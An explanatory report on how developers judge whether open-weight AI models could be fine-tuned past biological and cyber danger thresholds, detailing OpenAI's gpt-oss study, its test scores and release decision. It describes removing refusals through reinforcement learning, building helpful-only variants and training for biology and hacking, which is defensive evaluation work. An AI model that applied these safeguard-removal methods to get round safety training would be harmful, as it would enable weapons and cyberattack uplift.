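# How developers judge whether open-weight AI models could be fine-tuned past a danger threshold

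## Open weights, danger thresholds and fine-tuning by attackers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Several AI companies have promised to hold back, or specially protect, any model that could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. To keep that promise, a company that intends to publish weights has to examine its finished model and also estimate how dangerous other people could make it by training it further.

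### What leaves with the weights and what stays behind

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Finding good values is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids that cost and can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples so that the weights suit a new purpose. Developers with little money use fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, but the same procedure also works for harmful purposes. Most open-weight releases are not fully open source, because the training data and code stay private,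 but fine-tuning requires neither.

A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, close the accounts of people who misuse the service, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Almost none of these protections work once the weights are published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can ship filters alongside the weights, but that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. The developer also can't monitor use or ban accounts, because requests no longer pass through its servers. The protections that remain are those that training has put into the weights, mainly the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes ignorance of a dangerous subject, if the developer kept that subject out of the training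 data.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that customers can also override refusals in some closed, hosted models through the fine-tuning services that the hosts sell. A host can cut off a customer who does this, which is not possible once someone has downloaded a model's weights.

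Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues observe, the company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it published later that year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people find open models, can take down a model's page, which stops many casual users. But copies remain on private disks and anywhere else people have posted them, so the developer cannot undo the release.

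An attacker also does not have to do the fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download and run. Part of this already happens routinely. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models online that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

### Thresholds, and how a developer finds that a model has crossed one

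A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or withhold release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and most of those nine include one for biological weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat.

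For example, someone who has taken a few biology courses may want to produce a known pathogen but keep failing at the laboratory work, even with textbooks and a search engine. A model is above the threshold if it diagnoses each failure well enough for the person to succeed, and below it if it merely repeats the textbooks.

A model's uplift is the difference between what this person can do with it and what they could do without it. Companies choose their own baseline for "without it." OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses a world without generative AI. On either baseline, a model can provide uplift even if it is no more helpful to this person than last year's chatbots.

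Researchers can measure uplift directly by comparing people who do a task with the model to people who do it without. Nobody can run that experiment on an actual weapon, so developers rely on proxy evaluations, which are harmless or partial tests whose scores stand in for the dangerous ability. In a typical one, the model has to find the mistake in an ordinary laboratory protocol. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each of its automated proxies, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model *may* have reached the real threshold.

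A proxy can overstate or understate the danger. A model might do well on written troubleshooting questions and still be of little use to a novice with poor manual skills. Or its score might be too low because testers failed to get its best work out of it. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the training, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The same weights can score much higher with a web browser and more time to reason than when a tester only types in the question. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people will later manage with the model. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, particularly for a model that strangers will be able to work on for years.

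The developer uses this evidence to make a threshold determination, a finding that the model has or has not reached the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The group also weighs how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not decide the finding. In one sentence of an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, for example, OpenAI announced that it was treating two of them as High in both biology and cybersecurity. Both are hosted models, and OpenAI responded with safeguards it already had in place. A developer of open weights that reaches the same finding has far fewer safeguards to respond with, so its release decision depends much more on the finding itself.

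### What exactly does the developer test?

The simplest approach is to test the model as released. This shows what an ordinary user will get, but little about what an attacker could get by fine-tuning the model, because a well-trained model refuses to answer dangerous questions and a refusal usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

To tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only refuses to provide it, a developer can build a helpful-only variant, a copy trained to comply with requests that the released version refuses. This training removes refusals without adding knowledge. An attacker with modest resources could produce roughly the same thing. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though Tse and colleagues add that the very largest models require substantial computing power and expertise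 to fine-tune or even to run.

Capability training goes further. The developer imitates an attacker who gathers material in a dangerous field and trains the model to get better at it, perhaps with tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss and called it malicious fine-tuning, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Wallace and colleagues point out that the person doing the training need not have bad intentions, since better performance on dangerous tasks could be a by-product of fine-tuning for general science or defensive security work. How much an attacker could gain varies by model. Where the developer has already trained a model hard, Wallace and colleagues expected further training to bring targeted improvements but no dramatic shift in general ability.

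Both procedures count as elicitation, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them as separate techniques. A developer that reports having "fine-tuned the model for testing" could have done either one, and the finding can depend on which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's test has 100 questions about creating a biological threat and its indicative threshold is 60 correct answers.

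| Version tested | Questions answered | Correct | Against a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as released | 10 | 5 | Far below |
| Helpful-only variant | 100 | 52 | Below |
| Model after capability training | 100 | 67 | Above |

The released model looks almost harmless because it refuses most questions, but it can answer about half of all the questions correctly. The helpful-only variant shows this by scoring 52, which is still below the threshold. That score is reassuring only if nobody could raise it by eight points, and in this example capability training raises it by fifteen. A developer could truthfully publish any one of these rows as its result.

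The wording of the questions also matters. If the same developer had used 100 harmless troubleshooting questions, the released model would have answered nearly all of them and scored close to the helpful-only variant. In practice, tests usually use harmless questions like these. Most of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues used were harmless, and only one of the four main ones led to substantial refusals. Removing refusals changes little on harmless tests, so a small difference between the two versions' scores on them is not evidence of how well the refusals would hold up.

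*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what safeguards conceal, avoids the problem by multiplying a measure of how readily the model responds to dangerous questions by its accuracy on benign questions in the same field. With the invented figures above, and 52% accuracy on the benign questions, the released model scores 0.10 × 0.52, or about 0.05, and the helpful-only variant scores 1.00 × 0.52, or 0.52. The difference is the "safety gap". *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that the gap widened as models got larger, but it studied only two model families, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. A likely reason is that, without refusals, the product depends only on the model's competence, and larger models are more competent. The paper acknowledges that the product will exaggerate the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at benign ones. The product also leaves out anything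 that capability training might add.

### Danger in itself and danger added

A developer that has settled on 67 as the accurate score still has to decide what to compare it with. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses, whatever other models are available. Marginal risk is the danger its release adds to that of models and tools already available. To estimate marginal risk, a developer compares the new model with an existing one, called the reference model.

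Absolute and marginal risk can lead to opposite decisions. If the model scores 67 against a threshold of 60, its absolute risk is high. But if anyone can already download a rival that reaches 68 after the same training, an attacker gains almost nothing from the new release, so its marginal risk is low. A developer would withhold the weights if it judged by absolute risk but publish them if it judged by marginal risk. The opposite mismatch is milder. A model that scores 40 when the best open rival scores 20 is a big step for open models, and nearly all of any danger it poses is new, but it is still well below the threshold.

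Judging a release by its marginal risk is appealing because withholding something that everyone already has protects nobody, but small increases can add up over several releases. If six models in a row each score four points higher than the last, the best open score rises from 40 to 64 and passes the threshold, even though no single developer has added more than four points. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well, and Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases accumulate.

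### Practice before 2025

Developers have only recently begun testing deliberately altered versions of their models. According to Wallace and colleagues, the reports on earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, estimated possible harms by measuring how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They consider this evidence useful but see a key flaw in that it describes only the released version. This flaw was already known at the time. Researchers had been publishing demonstrations since 2023 that fine-tuning removes refusals from open models, and in July 2024 a US government agency, the NTIA, wrote in a report on open weights that direct access to the weights lets people remove safety features.

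In April 2025, OpenAI added to its rules that the effort testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities should depend on the access outsiders will have, and that testers should fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights. The gpt-oss study followed that August. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice and regulation in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

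Written guidance has since become firmer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analysing the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. In November, Tse and colleagues went further and asked developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it. In the invented example above, that means using the score of 67.

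## OpenAI's gpt-oss study: how the model was fine-tuned and what it scored

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They fine-tuned private copies to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, then compared them with human experts and other AI models. They mainly compared the copies with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. The copies scored below o3 on most tests, and mostly close to or slightly above the best open-weight models of the time.

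gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion of them at a time, and it runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. It reads and writes only text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the model, training took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training text, using filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI released a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, on the same day, but made its dangerous fine-tuned copies only from the larger one.

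The study appeared alongside the model and later at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The original abstract ended with the statement that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the conference version, by Wallace and colleagues, instead ends with the view that the net new harm from the release is limited. Both abstracts describe the same method and comparisons.

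OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers did no special training for it. They reasoned that gpt-oss's training already covered so many software and research tasks that more would add little. They tested the released model and a copy that doesn't refuse requests, and both fell clearly short of High. High here means the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

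### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they benefit when OpenAI publishes the weights.

The cost of chip time alone would not stop such an attacker from training a comparable model. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 2.1 million H100-hours cost about $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The main obstacle must instead be a lack of the data, know-how and many preliminary experiments behind a model like gpt-oss.

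OpenAI was better equipped to play the attacker than most real attackers would be. It used the in-house software it uses to train its own reasoning models, and some of its biology data came from specialists. However, the study's assumption about attackers does not cover better-funded or more patient organisations. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that better model, and OpenAI did not estimate how far they would get.

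### Removing the refusals

The biology copy and the hacking copy began with the same reinforcement learning step. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics or programming and to train them to refuse unsafe requests. Here the researchers instead rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests.

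Wallace and colleagues trained a helpful-only variant of gpt-oss, reducing its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%. They needed to adjust the training settings only mildly. The variant scored about the same as the original model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged its general ability. OpenAI had made helpful-only variants of its hosted models in the same way.

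### Training for biology and for hacking

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and continued the reinforcement learning. The model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found. Earlier OpenAI work had shown that browsing considerably raises scores on biology tests.

The training questions came from public biology data sets and from private material that OpenAI had developed with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience in national-security work on dangerous pathogens. OpenAI also created a data set for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at this task. The researchers had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them. METR had recommended training data of this kind.

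OpenAI trained the hacking copy on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program, or decodes something, to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The challenges came from high-school contests, university contests and contests not classified by level, on subjects including cryptography, websites, digital forensics and the analysis of compiled programs. The model used a terminal in an isolated environment with common security-testing software installed.

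This copy could browse the web too, which created a risk of cheating because people often post solutions to old contests. The researchers had o3 compile a list of sites with solutions and blocked them all. They also blocked any page that contained the flag, and any page that contained the challenge's name unless that name was a generic term. They saw no cheating after that.

### Four biology tests

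Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests of their own. Two of them cover troubleshooting, or figuring out why an experiment failed.

**ProtocolQA** has 108 questions, which OpenAI adapted from a public multiple-choice set by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question takes a published laboratory procedure, introduces a serious error, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. An invented example is a recipe for growing bacteria that gives the wrong incubation temperature, so nothing grows. OpenAI removed the answer options, so the model has to write a short answer. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. The expert baseline is 54%, and the median expert scored 42%. The paper describes the 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI calls it a consensus score in the model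 card. The fine-tuned model scored far below even the median expert, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

For **TroubleshootingBench**, a new test, biologists with PhDs wrote out unpublished procedures they had used in the laboratory, so a model can't do well by remembering them. They wrote three questions for each procedure about errors in hands-on steps, such as breaking up a tissue sample. Fifty-two procedures passed a quality check, and the models and 12 other experts answered one question about each. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

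**Tacit Knowledge** is a multiple-choice test that OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific built and kept private. It asks about what people usually learn only by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. The experts' most common answer to each question, taken together, scores 80%. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

The questions in **Gryphon Free Response** require long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and an AI model grades the answers against detailed marking schemes. The expert baseline is about 20%. The original gpt-oss refused to answer the questions because they are openly about threats.

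The table gives the percentage scores from Wallace and colleagues' charts. "Biology training" means the specialist questions used in addition to browsing.

| Model | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 26.5 | 23.0 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 22.5 | 23.7 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing | 25.6 | 24.6 | 75.4 | 66.9 |
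| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 28.2 | 25.7 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | 39.2 | 32.2 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 23.8 | 18.4 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 74.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 22.1 | 16.7 | 67.8 | 76.8 |
| Expert baseline | 54 | 36.4 | 80 | 20 |

### What the training added

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. On Gryphon Free Response, the model's score rose from 0% to 62.5% once it stopped refusing. On Tacit Knowledge, browsing added about 8 points. The biology training, the part of the exercise that required specialist data, then added only 0.3 points on Tacit Knowledge, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 4.6 on Gryphon Free Response.

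The model's troubleshooting hardly improved. After the whole programme, which included a data set made specifically for this weakness, its ProtocolQA score had risen by 1.7 points, or about two questions out of 108. The score was still about half the expert baseline. METR considered this test especially important because it was the only one of four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

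The shortfall on TroubleshootingBench is less certain. The benchmark has 52 questions, each worth nearly two points, so the fine-tuned model missed the baseline by the equivalent of five or six questions. If the questions are treated as a random sample, a score of 26% has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests, because the experts answered the same questions. But the baseline is the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so it depends on the results of two or three of them, and a different dozen could have produced a noticeably different baseline.

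On Gryphon Free Response, every model that answered the questions scored more than three times the expert baseline, including o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. The test shows that refusals were hiding a great deal of knowledge, but OpenAI evidently doesn't consider a model High just because it beats the baseline.

According to the paper's text, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on Tacit Knowledge, but the chart shows o3 about one point ahead, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. Either way, the two models scored almost the same. The researchers also asked the model each question repeatedly and took its most common answer, which didn't raise the score.

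The fine-tuned gpt-oss's advantage over existing open-weight models varied by test. On Gryphon Free Response, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking beat it without extra training, and on Tacit Knowledge, Kimi K2 came within about a point of it. On the two troubleshooting tests, gpt-oss was ahead of all three rivals even before OpenAI fine-tuned it. After fine-tuning, it led the best of them by 4.4 points on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing the frontier. That is a fair summary of the four tests together, but the lead was largest on TroubleshootingBench, which tests the practical skill that OpenAI's researchers had found hardest to teach.

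### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also gave a fine-tuned copy to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for outside testing on four biology tests. The first, on virology, asks about failed laboratory work with viruses. Because gpt-oss can't process images, all the models answered a text-only selection of 101 questions. Human experts average 22% on the full test, which includes images, so their score is only roughly comparable. The second test covers the knowledge needed to work with certain pathogens, and the third covers common molecular biology methods. The last, World-Class Biology, has 70 open questions that only a few specialists could answer.

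For comparison, the researchers included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product, to estimate what DeepSeek R1 could do with a web browser.

| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
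| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | no score | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

The fully trained copy beat Perplexity's product by 3 to 5 points on three of the tests and lost to it by 8 points on virology. Wallace and colleagues give o3 scores for three tests, and the copy beat o3 on two of them, by 4.6 points on human pathogens and 1.3 on molecular biology. The claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss underperforms o3 therefore holds overall but not on every test.

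On three of the four tests, the copy with biology training scored lower than the copy that only had its refusals removed and a browser added. On virology, the copy without a browser scored highest. The differences are small enough to be partly noise, but an attacker can use whichever copy works best for each task. A worst-case estimate should therefore take the highest score in each column, which for virology is 42.2 rather than 36.4.

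SecureBio's tests went beyond question sets to include biological design tasks, tasks for AI agents and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model generally better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". There was some uncertainty about the browsing software SecureBio had used with R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 had also come out by the time SecureBio finished, so OpenAI ran further comparisons of its own and found both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

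### Hacking contests and simulated networks

The main hacking test was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that the model had not trained on. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned copy scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points lower than o3. The researchers left out its scores on university-level challenges because it had trained on those challenges.

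The second test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model has to plan a whole attack and carry it out across the network, for example by getting into an online shop and then moving from one of its machines to the next, whereas a contest puzzle usually has one vulnerable program and one flag. OpenAI used five scenarios, four of which it rated fairly easy, and ran each 30 times. Every model scored 0% without hints.

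The researchers also gave the models a rough plan of the attack. The paper's wording suggests that some runs then succeeded, but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints. A test on which every model scores zero shows that none was close to running such an attack alone, but not whether fine-tuning brought gpt-oss any closer.

Next, the researchers looked at persistence. An attacker who fails can try again, so they estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this curve to their results:

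solved after *k* attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much each new attempt adds. If attempts are independent, α is 1. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so α is usually lower and extra attempts help less and less. With a made-up *p* of 0.15, it would take nine independent attempts to reach a 75% chance of success, but about 210 attempts if α were 0.4.

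For gpt-oss, the curve gave an estimate of 367 attempts. Someone searching a copy of open-source code for weaknesses on their own computers could make that many, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off alarms long before then. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and it is probably a long extrapolation, since the model made only 16 attempts at each challenge in OpenAI's standard test.

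OpenAI tried three other ways of improving the hacking score. One was to train gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions by a forerunner of o3. Another was to have the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. The third was to allow repeated attempts. None added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought the model up to o3's level.

### Why biology gained more than hacking

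In biology, gpt-oss had two easy ways to improve. It had been refusing questions it could answer, and it could look up facts it didn't know. On the hacking tests, the original model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something helpful by browsing in only 4%.

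The model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks with tools, and the researchers were not surprised that further training on hacking puzzles made little difference. If they are right, an open-weight model's hacking ability depends mainly on how well its developer has trained it to handle long tasks in general, and attackers can add little by training it on hacking.

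The small training set is another possible explanation. The model was trained on 264 puzzles, none of them at the professional level on which the researchers tested it. A larger and harder set might have taught it more, but the study includes no experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

### Where the estimates may be too low

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a determined attacker might do better than they did. One is that their data sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for example, had plenty of cryptography but no "zero-days", which are flaws in actual software that its makers don't yet know about. An attacker with more and better data could train a more capable model, so this limit makes gpt-oss look safer than it is.

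The basic tools also make the scores too low. The models had a browser or a terminal, with little software to organise their work. Other researchers have raised hacking scores by having one AI agent plan an attack and assign parts of it to others, or by keeping a running record of what the agents have learned. Since many of gpt-oss's failures involved poor time management and abandoned plans, this kind of help might have suited it particularly well. The imitation and sampling experiments didn't test it, so they don't show how much it would have raised the scores.

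The third gap, which may matter most for biology, is that the researchers did no further pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to make better use of what it knows, so a developer who wanted to add a lot of knowledge would normally go back to pretraining. An attacker might collect the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out and train gpt-oss on them. The study does not measure what that would achieve, so again any error is likely to be an underestimate of the danger.

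OpenAI had halved some of the biology-related text in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model performed about as well as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, on both general and biology tests. If that text mattered a great deal, gpt-oss should have been noticeably weaker at biology than a model with similar general ability trained on more of it. The reduction apparently had little effect, which gives a little indirect evidence that restoring the text might also have little effect.

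The evidence is weak, though. The two models differ in many other ways, any of which could have hidden a loss in biology performance. Halving the text on a subject is also a mild change, because a model may learn most of what it needs from the half that remains. The comparison doesn't show what a model would gain from training on material that OpenAI had removed completely.

### Where gpt-oss may look worse than it was

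The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. OpenAI tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking without fine-tuning them and, in its own biology tests, without a browser, though it used specially written prompts to get round their refusals to answer questions about biological threats. It gave the fine-tuned gpt-oss every advantage it could, so the comparison probably exaggerates that model's lead and therefore the marginal risk of releasing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* supports this reading, since it found that removing safeguards substantially raised dangerous capabilities.

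The gain gpt-oss got from browsing gives a rough estimate of the bias. Browsing added about 8 points to its score on Tacit Knowledge. If Kimi K2 gained as much, its score would rise from 74.6% to about 83%, well above the fine-tuned gpt-oss and above the expert consensus of 80%. On TroubleshootingBench, browsing added less than one point to gpt-oss's score, so it would probably have done little to close the rivals' 7-point gap.

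This bias makes it safer to conclude that gpt-oss added little. But because nobody applied the same training to the rivals, the study does not show how dangerous the open-weight models already available could become, which also matters for assessing absolute risk.

OpenAI's in-house training software also probably made gpt-oss seem more dangerous than it would be in most attackers' hands. A group with a similar budget but less experience might have got less out of the same data.

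Most of the biology tests are proxies, so they can overstate or understate the danger. Scores also vary randomly by several points, which makes it hard to rank models that have similar scores.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single chip, so more people can run it than could run a much larger model with the same scores, and its release may therefore add more risk than the comparison suggests. But without a browser, it gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 75% for o4-mini. A novice who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones might get less useful help than the biology scores suggest.

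### How far open models have moved since

These scores are all for models from mid-2025. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they were released during the study. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

Hosted models have since gone well beyond o3, the strongest model in the comparison, as OpenAI's High finding for two GPT-5.6 models indicates. The best downloadable models are only months behind hosted ones, so they have very probably passed o3 on tests of this kind too. An exact comparison is harder because outsiders can't run private tests such as Tacit Knowledge on newer models. An open-weight model released today that scored below o3 would be well behind those that people can already download.

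## OpenAI's gpt-oss decision: from test scores to a finding below the threshold

Before OpenAI could publish gpt-oss-120b, its own rules required it to decide whether the fine-tuned copies had reached High capability. That decision took judgment as well as test scores. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that its Safety Advisory Group had found the copies below High in biology and hacking. The evidence supports the hacking finding fairly well, but the biology finding depends mainly on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting and on criteria that OpenAI has not published.

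### What counts as High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. It is rated Critical, the next level up, if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

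In biology and chemistry, a model rated High can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI expects such a model to make terror attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent. In cybersecurity, a High model removes a bottleneck that now limits how many attacks people can carry out. It might run a whole attack by itself against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

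These definitions describe what people could do with a model but contain no test scores, so someone has to decide which scores would mean that a novice could succeed.

If OpenAI rates a model High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. It might argue that the model refuses harmful requests even from people who try to trick it, that monitoring catches misuse in time, or that only trusted people have access. None of these arguments works for published weights. High models also require security controls, which are largely meant to keep outsiders from getting the weights. A High finding would therefore almost certainly have stopped the release of gpt-oss, although OpenAI has no explicit rule against publishing the weights of a High model.

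The framework has one exception, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An open-weight release could hardly meet that last condition unless the other developer had also published its model's weights. Because gpt-oss was below High, OpenAI did not need the exception.

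### What the Safety Advisory Group found

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, makes recommendations that senior management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. None of these people are independent of OpenAI, which is one reason the outside reviews matter.

The released version of gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds in biology, hacking and AI research. The group then looked at the fine-tuned copies and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or hacking "even with robust fine-tuning" on OpenAI's own training software. OpenAI gives two reasons for the biology finding in the model card. The model fell short of the indicative thresholds on complex troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, and it can't read images, which limits its use in work that depends on looking at results. The second reason is weaker,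 since other downloadable models can read images.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. The framework doesn't require this for a model below High, but OpenAI asked because gpt-oss had shown the most capability in biology. It reports no equivalent exercise for hacking.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the capabilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the fine-tuned gpt-oss, though no single open model led consistently. The conclusion depended partly on timing, because two of the rivals, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the study. A few weeks earlier, with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison, OpenAI would have had more trouble reaching it. The conclusion also depends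 on the word "significantly", because gpt-oss was still ahead of all three rivals at troubleshooting.

OpenAI therefore judged both the absolute and the marginal risk acceptable, so it never had to decide which should take priority. It hasn't explained what it would have done with a model below the High threshold but well ahead of every other open model.

### The argument from o3

Wallace and colleagues, who ran the fine-tuning study, place gpt-oss by comparing it with o3. Their argument has three premises:

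1. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scores below o3 on most tests.
2. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.
3. A model that scores below o3 is less dangerous than o3.

If all three are true, the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High as well.

The scores mostly support the claim that gpt-oss is behind o3. In the model card, o3 comes first on four of the five biology tests, and OpenAI names no leader on the fifth, which consists of long questions about creating a biological threat. Wallace and colleagues mention one exception, Tacit Knowledge, where their text, though not their chart, shows the fine-tuned gpt-oss a point ahead. The fine-tuned model also had small leads on two of SecureBio's tests, while o3 was 11 points ahead on ProtocolQA. The evidence that gpt-oss is behind is convincing for troubleshooting, but the two models were about equal on factual knowledge.

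The judgment that o3 was below High is open to doubt because o3 was, as METR describes it, "close to" the threshold. In July 2025, weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, as High in biology. This was a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice enough to meet the threshold. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a more general practice of treating models as over a threshold when the company could not rule out that they had reached it.

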